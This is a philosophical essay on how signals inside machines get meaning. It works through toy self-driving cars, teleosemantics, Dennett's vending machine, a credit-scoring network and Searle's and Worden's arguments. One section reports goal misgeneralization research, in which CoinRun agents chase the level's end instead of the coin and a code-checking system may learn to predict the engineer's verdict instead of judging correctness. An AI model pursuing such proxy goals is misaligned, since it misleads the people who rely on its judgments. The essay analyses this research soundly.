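### Counting the bits that keep a system going

A theory of success needs a standard of success. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) use the system's own survival as that standard. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing.

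1. Choose a system, an environment and a length of time, and choose a *viability function*, which gives a number for how far the system still exists when the time is up.
2. Measure how much information the system's states carry about the environment at the start.
3. Scramble part of this information, so that the system's states no longer distinguish certain situations from one another. Leave the rules by which the system and the environment develop as they were.
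4. Let both run on, and compare the system's viability with what it would have been without the scrambling.
5. Find the scrambling that destroys the most information while leaving viability unchanged. Whatever information is left is semantic.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the idea with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble any faster over a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean is much the same an hour later. But birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die if they are moved to a random forest, so their memories contain information that matters to their survival.

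Their main viability function is negative entropy, which is high when a system stays within a small range of its possible states, as living things must. They also consider the probability that the system ends up in a state where it can still maintain itself. The example below uses this probability because the arithmetic is simpler.

An animal has time to search only one bank of a stream before winter. The food is equally likely to be on the left bank or the right. A stone in the water is equally likely to be light or dark, independently of where the food is. The animal remembers both facts correctly, so its memory holds 2 bits of information about the stream. It searches the bank where it remembers the food to be. It survives the winter with probability 0.9 if it finds the food and 0.3 if it does not.

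If we scramble what it remembers about the stone, it still finds the food and its chance stays at 0.9. If we scramble what it remembers about the food, it picks the right bank only half the time, and its chance falls to

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6.

One of the two bits is therefore meaningful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the meaningful fraction of the information the semantic efficiency, which is 0.5 here. They define the content of a particular state as what it still indicates about the environment once all the meaningless information is removed. For the memory "food on the left, dark stone", the content is that the food is on the left and that the stone is as likely to be light as dark.

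| Animal | Memory intact | Stone scrambled | Food scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the bank where it remembers food | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Searches the opposite bank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An animal that has the same memory but always searches the opposite bank would do better if it forgot where the food was. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a similar case, a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims the other way. They say such information has negative value but still counts as semantic, because scrambling it changes the organism's chances of survival.

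The measure can also show that a system has more detail than it needs. In one model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. It knows exactly where the food is, which takes about 2.32 bits, but it can eat anything within one step. It therefore needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or within reach, which takes about 1.37 bits. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies the same idea to a forager that keeps taking in information as it moves about. The forager could lose some of its correlations with its environment without harm, but below a certain threshold, each further bit lost affected its ability to persist.

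Some information helps only indirectly. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016), calls a correlation "directly meaningful" for a bacterium if erasing it changes the bacterium's chance of starving. He then widens the definition to include correlations whose loss would make it harder to acquire directly meaningful information. In a car, a state that keeps the camera pointing at the lamp would count as meaningful only under the wider definition, since pointing a camera doesn't by itself prevent a crash.

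### Why survival suits a bacterium better than a car

Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose survival because they wanted a goal that belongs to the system, not to the scientist studying it. Tomorrow's share prices are valuable information for a trader who wants money, but the economist is the one who assumes that goal. An organism must maintain itself to continue existing, whatever anyone assumes about it.

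This way of defining meaning can be applied to a car. Mindt (2021), in *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal*, a paper on consciousness, presents it as independent of what a system is made of, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert intend their definition for any physical system. But a car's survival has little to do with what the car is for, since it would last longest if we left it in a garage. Scrambling its information about traffic lights would cause collisions with other vehicles, so that information counts as meaningful, as we would hope. Hitting a pedestrian, however, may only dent the bonnet. Scrambling the car's information about pedestrians would therefore hardly change its chance of lasting the year, and the measure would class almost all of this information as meaningless.

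We could measure something else, such as the proportion of journeys on which nobody gets hurt. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function in their framework too, but they require it to make sense for any physical system, including rocks and galaxies. The proportion of safe journeys doesn't meet that requirement, because rocks and galaxies don't make journeys. It is a goal that people have for cars. An engineer can still scramble a car's states and count the harm, and researchers test what neural networks use in broadly similar ways, but the result measures what the information is worth to road users rather than to the car.

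### What the planner in Car B takes a 1 to mean

Defining meaning by use gives a sensible result for Car C. Its planner stops on 0 and goes on 1, so 0 means stop and 1 means go. Its camera module sets the right code every time, and only the manual is wrong. We no longer need to say that Car C makes two errors that cancel out. The same reasoning applies to any relabelling, which just moves each meaning to a new code.

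Car B's camera module sets the signal to 1 for red, and its planner drives on when it receives a 1. By Ukachoke's definition, 1 therefore means "go" for this planner. This is more useful to a pedestrian about to step off the kerb than the meaning given in the manual, because it predicts what the car will do. But the definition also makes the planner seem faultless, since it drives on when it receives "go". Any fault seems to lie in the camera module, which sends "go" at every red light even though it works exactly as its engineers planned.

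Under success semantics, at least something is false. Driving on succeeds if the way is clear, so in Car B a 1 means that the way is clear. The camera module sets the 1 when the lamp is red, which is when cross traffic is most likely, so the 1 is likely to be false. The same analysis applies to Car E, which comes from the country where red means go. At home, its 1 was true, because drivers on the other road stopped when Car E's lamp was red. Here, the 1 has the same content but is often false. This seems a fair description of what happened to Car E, but it is less satisfying for Car B, because the engineers think the planner has a bug, whereas under success semantics the falsehood is in the number the planner received.

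### "Go" and "the road is clear"

An engineer who works out Car C's code by watching it could write either "go" or "the road is clear" beside the 1. The first is an instruction, which the car may or may not carry out, while the second is a description, which may be true or false. The planner responds to a 1 in only one way, so its behaviour gives her no reason to prefer either. Lewis noticed the same thing in his signalling games, where a single lantern in the church tower could mean that the British are coming by land or that Revere should prepare for them to come by land.

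Millikan argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that the simplest signals describe and direct at once. She names them after a two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call informs her chicks where the food is and brings them to eat it. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where there is nectar and sends them there. Millikan doesn't think that such a signal is a description with an instruction added. The chick need not first learn that there is food by the fence, then work out from its desire for food that it should go there. People use such signals too. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" describes the family's manners and tells the child to pick up a fork.

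The state 1 in the ordinary car fits this pattern. Its description is false if the camera module sets it when nothing is coming, and the car doesn't carry out its instruction if the brakes fail. Someone documenting the state needs to record both the description and the instruction, since a test of the camera module alone would not reveal the brake failure.

Car D's planner also has an emergency flag, so a 1 sometimes leads to stopping and sometimes to edging across the junction. Here "the lamp is red" seems a better translation than "stop". Lewis similarly treated a signal as more like a statement if it leaves the receiver to work out what to do, and more like a command if the sender has already settled that. An engineer could still translate Car D's 1 as the instruction "stop unless the flag is up". But if the planner also took account of the car's speed, the state of the road and a police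 officer waving it on, the instruction would have to repeat most of the planner's program, while "the lamp is red" would stay the same. The more ways a consumer can combine a signal with others, the stronger the case for calling the signal a description.

### If meaning is use, can a system misread a signal?

Suppose a code s means whatever the planner does in response to it, which is π(s). To misread s, the planner would have to respond with something other than π(s), but π(s) is whatever its response is. On this definition no planner could misread a signal, and "the planner in Car B takes red for go" could not be a complaint about the planner.

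Ukachoke's definition has the same problem. A student of Chinese sees 意识 (*consciousness*), confuses it with the similar word 意思 (*meaning*), and writes down "meaning". By this definition, the word means "meaning" to her because she has incorporated that reading into her later activities. We could call her reading a mistake because it differs from other readers', but the definition provides no reason to count theirs as the correct one.

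Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) made the link between meaning and use famous, was writing about words that many people share. One speaker can use a word wrongly because there is a common practice to depart from. Drivers share a practice too, so we can say that Car B breaks the rules of the road. The code between its camera module and its planner has no such shared practice, because the planner may be the only thing that uses it.

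We might instead define meaning by the planner's usual response, so that an unusual one counts as an error. If an electrical fault makes the ordinary planner drive on a 1 once in a million times, it has misread the signal on that occasion. This definition handles occasional glitches, but it fails for a consistent bug like Car B's. Car B drives on a 1 every time, so driving is its usual response and wouldn't count as an error. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, made a similar point about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone can be disposed to make the same mistake in addition repeatedly, so we can't infer what he means by "plus" from the answers he is disposed to give.

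Kolchinsky and Wolpert can say that a system uses its information badly, because their measure allows information to have negative value. But the measure describes how the system performs across a range of starting conditions. The animal that always searches the wrong bank has a bad policy, and the measure doesn't identify any particular search as a misreading of its memory.

Success semantics does better with single occasions. If an action fails because the world was not as the signal required, the signal was false that time. But an action fails only relative to what somebody wants or needs. If Car B arrives at a red lamp, its camera module sets the signal to 1, and the planner drives on, whether that 1 is true depends on whose success we count.

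| Whose success counts | What a 1 means in Car B | Red lamp, traffic coming | Red lamp, road empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers who want to arrive quickly and unhurt | The way is clear | false | true |
| Police who want drivers to obey the lamps | The lamp is green | false | false |
| A saboteur who wants a collision | Cross traffic is coming | true | false |

Passengers and police are a more realistic example than the saboteur, and they disagree about an empty junction at three in the morning. For people, Whyte could appeal to the agent's own desires, but he then had to explain what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991) identifies a desire's goal, roughly, with the outcome that normally satisfies it and reinforces the behaviour that led there. A simple planner has no desires, but if its makers trained it with rewards, the outcomes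 that reinforced its behaviour might serve instead. Millikan would also look to the past, asking which effects of the consumer's earlier responses explain why it now responds as it does. By that standard, a 1 would mean something different in a planner that its makers had rewarded for safe arrivals than in one that a saboteur had rewarded for collisions, even if the two contained exactly the same numbers.

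## Training history and the difference between a new meaning and a mistake

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a diseased heart can fail at it on every beat. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain meaning through functions of this kind. On these theories, a signal means whatever its history gave it the function of indicating, and it is false if it occurs without that thing. This gives us a standard of correctness that we lacked when we defined meaning as use alone, so Car B's planner can now be wrong every time.

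In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished what a signal indicates from what it is supposed to indicate. A doorbell that rings because of a short circuit doesn't indicate a visitor, though indicating visitors is still its job. People gave the doorbell that job, but Dretske wanted jobs that depend on nobody's purposes, and he thought learning could create them. On his account, if a state in an animal's brain occurs when food is near, and learning makes the state trigger an approach for that reason, the state acquires the job of indicating food. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), likewise treats learning from feedback, alongside natural selection, as a source of functions.

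### How training gives a state a job

A very small car shows how this could work in a machine. Let x be 1 for a red lamp and −1 for a green one. The camera module multiplies x by a weight a, giving the internal state s = ax. The planner has a weight b, and it brakes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−bs)). The chance of the right action is then the same at both lamps:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−ab)).

Training uses a *loss*, a number that is high when the car does badly. Here it is −ln P.

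1. Start with arbitrary weights, say a = 0.5 and b = −0.2.
2. Show the car a lamp and compute the loss.
3. Work out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.
4. Change each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 1, add (1 − P)b to a and (1 − P)a to b.
5. Repeat.

| Updates | Camera weight a | Planner weight b | Chance of the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
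| 0 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 63% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 83% |

Before training, a positive state made the planner slightly less likely to brake. The first update reversed this, because positive states occurred with red lamps and braking at red lamps lowers the loss. This is the kind of explanation Dretske wanted, and it gives the positive state the function of indicating red. If mud on the lens later produces a positive state at a green lamp, the state misrepresents the lamp as red.

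With starting values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.2, the same updates lead to a = −1.27 and b = −1.25. This car drives equally well, but its state is negative at a red lamp, so training has produced a version of Car C. The state has a function even though nobody chose the code.

Natural selection preserves some variants out of many, whereas training calculates which small change would improve a single network. Someone who thinks functions require real competition between variants could therefore reject the comparison. But in both processes, the effects of a mechanism, or of slight changes to it, help explain why it now works as it does.

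### Two cars with the same weights

Suppose that Car B's makers trained it this way, and a memory fault then changed b from 1.25 to −1.25. Its chance of stopping at red would fall from 83% to 17%. Car E learned to go on red. If it started with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, six updates would have left it with a = 1.27 and b = −1.25, the same values Car B now has.

On a historical theory, Car B misreads red. Its state at a red lamp is true, but its planner no longer responds to that state as it was trained to. Car E's planner does respond as it was trained to, so it reads red correctly by the standard its training set, even though that reading is wrong under the rules of the road. An engineer could make both cars safe by reversing the sign of b, which would restore the reading Car B's planner learned in training but give Car E's planner a new one.

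Under success semantics, Car E's state meant that the way is clear. At home, the state occurred when the lamp was red and the way was clear, and these two conditions always occurred together. Here, the state is still true if its job was to indicate the red lamp, but often false if its job was to indicate a clear road.

### The vending machine that went to Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used an American drinks machine to ask when a state changes its meaning. The machine accepts US quarters by going into a state he calls Q, but it also goes into Q for some worthless metal slugs. We call accepting a slug a mistake because the machine's designers, owners and users want a quarter detector. Nothing inside the machine makes it a quarter detector rather than a detector of quarters or slugs.

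Now somebody moves the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas. Dennett reports that standard machines could not distinguish the ones minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. The machine works as before, but in Panama a US quarter counts as a slug.

Dennett's answer depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it detects balboas, then its state correctly identifies the first balboa. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing, though people may soon notice that it is useful and keep it for that reason. Dennett then imagines that the machine has a counter, which already stands at over 1.4 million when it arrives, and asks whether this memory of earlier coins should make a difference. He treats this as a practical question about how best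 to describe an artefact, with no deeper fact to discover.

Dennett thinks the same goes for people, which Dretske and others dispute. He imagines someone who builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until the year 2401. The robot finds its own energy and makes alliances with other robots. He argues that if the robot's states have only borrowed meaning because a person built it for their own purposes, then so do ours, because natural selection built us as machines for preserving genes. Natural selection left no record of what each trait is for, and he concludes that when two accounts of a function are equally well supported, neither is the true one.

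Dretske hoped to avoid this conclusion by letting a state's meaning develop during learning and stay fixed afterwards. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning. In machine learning, engineers can often mark it by freezing a network's weights before release, but they can also start training again. If we retrain Car E here by the same procedure, its chance of stopping at red rises from 17% to 49% after one update and passes 50% only after the fourth. We could date the new meaning from the first update, from the fourth, or from the point at which the car becomes reliable. Each choice is reasonable, and the table of weights would be the same whichever we made, so Dennett's answer seems right here, at least for a car.

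### A credit score and what it is about

Cappelen and Dever also appeal to history to explain what an AI system's outputs mean. In their main example, a bank's neural network, SmartCredit, gives Lucie a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit. They argue that she won't find the answer in the network's weights, just as nobody finds the value of a banknote by examining its threads.

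They model their proposal on Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and someone far along the chain can refer to the person while knowing little about them. SmartCredit's training can play a part similar to the naming. People labelled old cases as high or low risk, and a scoring function gave the network better scores for matching the labels. On this proposal, the training anchors the network's outputs to the property of being high risk.

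The network also has to apply that property to Lucie. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a state counts as applying a property to someone because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. They leave open whether this function comes from the designers, from whatever corresponds to survival for the system, or from people and the system working together.

Training labels can be wrong, which makes them a less secure basis for what a network's output means. In one of Cappelen and Dever's cases, a programmer, Pat, labels three people as high risk although they repaid their loans. If Pat's intention fixes the meaning, the network learned about high risk, but if the property that the labelled cases really share fixes it, the network learned about people who are high risk or one of those three. Cappelen and Dever would choose whichever theory gives users of the system the most knowledge.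 The bank's planned use of a score can therefore affect what the score means.

On Cappelen and Dever's theory, a change of meaning can look like a decline in accuracy. Suppose a bank retrains a program that predicts defaults, this time scoring it by how much money its decisions lose. The program now misses more small defaults but avoids the expensive ones. They think its "yes", which used to mean "safe from default", now means "safe from costly default", so it isn't making more errors. A loan officer who still reads "yes" the old way will be misled.

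They are less definite about a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might correct its trainers' mistakes, discover a more useful medical category, or end up tracking something of no interest. They find it plausible that many such questions have no settled answer until people adopt a way of using the outputs, which is close to Dennett's view of the vending machine. Their choice of the theory that gives users the most knowledge also works better for a score that people read than for the state p(x), which only the planner receives. They acknowledge that internal states are a harder problem.

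### When several meanings fit the training equally well

Historical theories have long had difficulty settling what a frog's signal means when it snaps at a fly, because it will also snap at a lead pellet. On Millikan's view, the signal means food, because snapping was useful when it got the frog food, and so the signal is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. Karen Neander, another philosopher who based content on function, held that the signal means something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to such things. On her view, the signal is true and the pellet just happens to be inedible. Fodor objected that if all the small dark things in the frog's past were flies, selection could not have favoured one content over the other.

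The same difficulty can be exact in a network. Give the small car a second input, the position of the lit lamp, with 1 for the top and −1 for the bottom. Its state is now

s = a₁ × colour + a₂ × position.

Every signal in training has red at the top and green at the bottom, so the two inputs are always equal. Each update therefore adds the same amount to a₁ and a₂, and the difference a₁ − a₂ keeps its initial value. At a signal mounted upside down, a red lamp gives s = a₁ − a₂, so the car's response there depends on that initial value.

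Two cars start training with b = −0.2. One has a₁ = 0.3 and a₂ = 0.2, and the other has these two values swapped. They receive the same updates and behave identically throughout training, but at an upside-down red signal the first leans towards stopping and the second towards going. The training feedback equally supports saying that the second car has misread red and saying that it has correctly read "bottom lamp".

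Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this kind of failure in agents that learn from rewards. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training, but they moved it to random reachable places for testing. The agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

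In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its makers rewarded. A raw success rate can hide this problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of an experiment on this problem, an agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage might only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

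Langosco and colleagues then asked what the agent had learned to pursue. Their agents had an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. In a test on 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to assign high value to the wall at the end of the level. To test whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, they made it permeable. An actor aiming for the wall should have stayed there or gone back to it, but in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

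The coin, the wall and the right-hand direction had all predicted reward in training. The same training left one part of the agent responding to the wall and the other, the actor, heading right, and neither seemed to be aimed at the coin. A follower of Neander could say that each part means whatever it actually came to respond to, if the training history includes what happened inside the network as well as the record of scenes and rewards. This may give definite answers, but it also implies that the actor has not misread anything when it runs past the coin, even though its makers rewarded it only for coins.

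Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when as few as 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, and it kept using the location as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

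A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), makes the conditions for a remedy more explicit. It studies training that tries to limit an agent's worst shortfall from the best possible reward. Engineers don't need to know in advance which wrong goal an agent might learn, but they do need to train it in situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, with a reward that is reliable there. For the car, they would need some correctly labelled upside-down signals to train on.

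In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, under every training condition, the same policies are best for both. They prove that training in such an environment may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, if the two goals lead to very different behaviour outside training and the training method is indifferent between agents that do best in training.

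Perfect labels do not remove the problem. In one of their examples, an engineer trains a system to say whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of judging whether the code is correct. The two policies give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. SmartCredit is ambiguous in the same way because its makers trained it on the verdicts of human credit assessors. Its score might represent Lucie's risk or how an assessor would have rated her.

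The theorem shows only that training may go wrong. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well, which isn't true of real networks. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The rewards hadn't favoured colour over shape, so something about the network or the training procedure had.

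### Whether designers return through the loss they chose

Designers have a great deal of influence over training because they choose the loss, the training data and the labels, so historical theories may seem to bring back the designers' intentions. Designers are like a farmer who breeds cows for milk. The farmer's wishes determine which cows have calves, but the calves inherit whatever went with high yields, including traits the farmer never noticed. The makers of the CoinRun agent wanted it to collect coins and rewarded exactly that.

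A coding error separates the loss from the intention more clearly. Suppose an engineer training the small car types a minus sign by mistake, so that the loss is low when the car goes at red. If the weights start at 0.5 and 0.2, they end at 1.27 and −1.25, through the same updates as in Car E. Under a historical theory based only on training, the two cars must be treated alike, so this one reads red correctly by its own standard. Cappelen and Dever accept a similar point about SmartCredit when they suggest that reversing its updates should reverse what its outputs mean. The engineer will still rightly call the car defective, but she is judging it by her plan for it.

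The choice of loss function can also affect meaning in ways that designers may not think about. Cappelen and Dever compare two common ones, the Brier score and log loss. If a network gives a high-risk person a 0.001 probability of being high risk instead of 0.01, the penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score and by 50% under log loss. Two teams with the same aim could use different loss functions and end up with networks that sort unusual applicants differently.

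### Swampman and the car nobody trained

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that chance assembles a perfect physical copy of him in a swamp. This copy, Swampman, walks and talks exactly as Davidson would. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so his states have never acquired any functions. If meaning requires a history, Swampman has no thoughts, which many people find hard to believe.

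Millikan and Neander accept the conclusion. They can say that a theory of what meaning is need not fit our intuitions about imaginary creatures, just as biologists who classify animals by descent need not count a chance replica of a cow as a cow. Shea's view makes the conclusion easier to accept, because a replica can soon begin to acquire functions as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from the results.

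A copy of a trained network has its weights because the original was trained, so it is not a swamp case. A true swamp car would need a fault that filled a blank memory with random numbers that happened to be 1.27 and 1.25. It would stop at red as often as the car that went through six updates, and an engineer could predict its driving without knowing where the numbers came from. If the fault had written 1.27 and −1.25 instead, the car would usually drive through red lights, like Cars B and E. On a strictly historical theory, this car would have no standard of its own, so it would neither misread red, as Car B does, nor read it correctly, as Car E does by its own standard.

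## Does a machine's state mean anything without someone to read it?

An engineer who examines the swamp car can label its positive state "red lamp". Because the state has no history, her label may seem to be its only meaning. Some philosophers and scientists think this is true of the states in every computer, however its makers built or trained it. They hold that a state inside a machine is just a voltage until somebody outside interprets it. Others agree that there is only a voltage, and conclude that we should stop asking what it means.

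### Searle's wall

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle went beyond his 1980 argument about programs and claimed that a thing runs a program only relative to an observer. He thought running a program was like being a paperweight. A stone is a paperweight only because somebody uses it as one, whereas it has its mass whether or not anyone weighs it. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes his thesis that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. Searle's example was the wall behind him, in which some pattern of moving molecules would match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor.

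Suppose the ordinary car meets a red lamp, then a green one, then another red one, so it stops, goes and stops. Meanwhile, a stone in the sun warms from 20.0 to 20.1 to 20.2 degrees. If we let 20.0 stand for "red, stop", 20.1 for "green, go" and 20.2 for "red, stop", the stone has gone through the same steps as the car's program.

The philosopher David Chalmers holds that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind. As Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Searle's claim threatens to make that thesis trivial. If every object has every computational structure, stones have minds too. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, take the absurdity of conscious stones as a reason to reject the idea that computation is enough for consciousness.

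Chalmers replies that a system implements a program only if it would also have behaved as the program specifies in situations that did not arise. The car would have gone if the first lamp had been green, whereas the stone would have been at 20.0 degrees whatever the lamp showed. In a 1996 paper he noticed that an object with a clock and a dial could still pass a simple version of this test, so he also required the separate parts of a computation to match separate parts of the object. *A Behavioural Foundation* similarly proposes a practical check, which is to try to program the object and see whether different stimuli make it behave differently.

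I think this reply answers the examples of the wall and the stone, because it rules out readings that ignore how an object would respond to a change. But it still allows more than one reading of some devices, and the simplest example is a circuit with two inputs.

### One gate that computes AND or OR

A logic gate combines two inputs into one output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Bishop and Nasuto describe a gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

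| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V is 1 and 0 V is 0 | If 5 V is 0 and 0 V is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| **Function** | | | **AND** | **OR** |

Nothing in the voltages makes one column more correct than the other. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the function a device computes always depends partly on the mapping an observer uses, although they grant that more complex circuits allow fewer consistent readings.

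We can put this gate in a car with two cameras, each of which sends 5 volts when it detects a red lamp, and connect the output to brakes that engage at 5 volts. We can then say that the car brakes if camera 1 *and* camera 2 detect red, or that it keeps going if camera 1 *or* camera 2 fails to detect red. Both descriptions fit the same driving, so the choice between them affects only the manual, as with the swapped codes in Car C.

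Observers have more to disagree about when a gate has three voltage levels. Suppose its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise. If only a high voltage counts as 1, this is an AND gate. If a middle voltage also counts as 1, it is an OR gate. The two readings group the voltages differently, so swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't turn one into the other.

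Such devices are the basis of what *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (Shagrir, 2020) calls the master argument. Some systems implement several automata (abstract machines defined by their states and the rules for moving between them) at the same time and in the same physical properties. Something must select the automaton that a system computes in a given setting, and Shagrir thinks the system's content does this. What the states represent would then help determine which mathematical function the system computes. In an earlier paper, Shagrir also held that anything can be conceived as a computer, and that being one is a matter of perspective.

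Frances Egan, an American philosopher of cognitive science, accepts that observers can interpret one device as either gate. But she argues in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the device's reaction to given voltages depends on its own causal organisation. Facts outside the device also matter, but only causal ones, such as how a difference in voltage affects its behaviour, and not facts about what represents what.

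A car's brakes illustrate her point. If we connect the three-level gate to brakes that respond only to a high voltage, the car stops only when both inputs are high. If the brakes also respond to a middle voltage, one high input is enough. No one has to interpret the gate to produce this visible difference. Shagrir is therefore right that the gate alone does not determine how to group its states, but in the car the brakes determine the grouping, and we would not ordinarily call brakes a reader.

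### Worden's argument from encoding

Robert Worden, of the Active Inference Institute in California, draws a much larger conclusion from the fact that a code's key lies outside the device. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* (Worden, 2025) compares a running computer to a book in an unknown script, which might be a laundry list or an account of the year's harvest. His argument is roughly as follows.

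1. All the information in a computer about the outside world is encoded. Voltages stand for bits, bits for numbers, and numbers for quantities in the world.
2. We could have chosen a different code at every stage. The information needed to decode the computer's states lies outside it, for example in the heads of its designers.
3. Without decoding, these states could be about anything, so they are not definitely about any one thing.
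4. Consciousness is often about definite things, such as a coffee cup.
5. Therefore, what happens inside a computer cannot amount to consciousness of things.
6. The information in a brain, considered as a neural computer, is also encoded, in the firing of neurons, and the key is not in the brain. But events in brains do give rise to consciousness.
7. Therefore, brains are not only computers.

Worden supports the second step with an example of two physically identical computers. We read a certain sequence of bits as the number N in one computer and as 10 to the power N in the other. If the first computer combines the codes for 2 and 3 and gives the code for 5, it has added. On the second reading, the same process has multiplied 100 by 1,000 and got 100,000, and measuring the voltages cannot show which operation took place.

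The example works because addition and multiplication have the same structure here. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the computer could be doing anything at all. Unlike subtraction, addition gives the same answer whichever number comes first. As long as we use one code for both inputs and the output, no renaming of the numbers will make this computer subtract. The machine's internal workings therefore rule out many readings, even if they leave more than one.

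### A robot that uses its own map

Worden gives the example of a floor-cleaning robot that at first bumps into obstacles A, B and C. As it does, it builds a digital map in its memory, and eventually it can steer around them. Worden says nobody could tell from the information inside the computer which memory locations refer to obstacle A, so the computer cannot know about A.

He accepts two ways of decoding the map. Designers can decode it using their knowledge of the code if the robot comes back for repair. The robot's motors and steering also decode it whenever they keep the robot from hitting A. He counts both as external, because the wheels are not part of the computer.

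They are part of the robot, however. If the third step of the argument is about the computer alone, the states may well be about nothing definite. Bishop and Nasuto give the example of a chess program whose output could move pieces in a game or control a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation. If someone took the robot's computer out and wired it to such lamps, its map would no longer guide anything around a chair. But while the computer is in the robot, the map does guide it, and a false entry will send the robot into the furniture.

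Much of the decoding also happens before the signal reaches the wheels. The program that turns the map into steering commands is in the same computer as the map. An engineer with only the computer could trace which memory locations affect which output, and might discover that the locations form a grid. She would still need to know what the outputs drive and how the sensors work, but that information might fit on a page.

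Worden might object that including the wheels in the system doesn't settle what the map means. He rejects a similar proposal about brains, in which a second computation contains the key to the first, because that key would itself be encoded and would need another key, and so on without end. But this regress arises only if every decoding produces another code for someone to read, and the robot's decoding ends in the movement of a wheel.

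Worden's account of bacteria comes close to accepting this. A sensor produces one chemical when food is near, and a reaction turns this into a second chemical, which makes the bacterium move. Following earlier work on biological computing, Worden says that the bacterium's own body does the encoding and decoding. He notes that this resembles Millikan's theory, in which a signal's content depends on its consumer. On this account, something must use the signal, but the bacterium's own body can do so without an outside person to read it.

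His remaining defence is that decoding into actions differs from the decoding that conscious experience requires. That may be true. A robot can avoid a chair without experiencing anything, and its steering isn't evidence that it does. But the argument then depends on a further premise about what experience requires, which doesn't follow from the fact that computers use codes. Whatever we decide about consciousness, the robot's map can be about a chair in the sense that matters for steering.

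### If brains use codes too

Worden applies his argument to brains as well as computers. Scientists know a little about how neurons encode colours and positions, but that knowledge isn't available inside the brain of a person who sees a coffee cup. If lacking a key to the code makes a computer's states meaningless, it should make the firing of neurons meaningless too. But people have thoughts about coffee cups, so either brains contain something besides encoded information or one of the premises is wrong.

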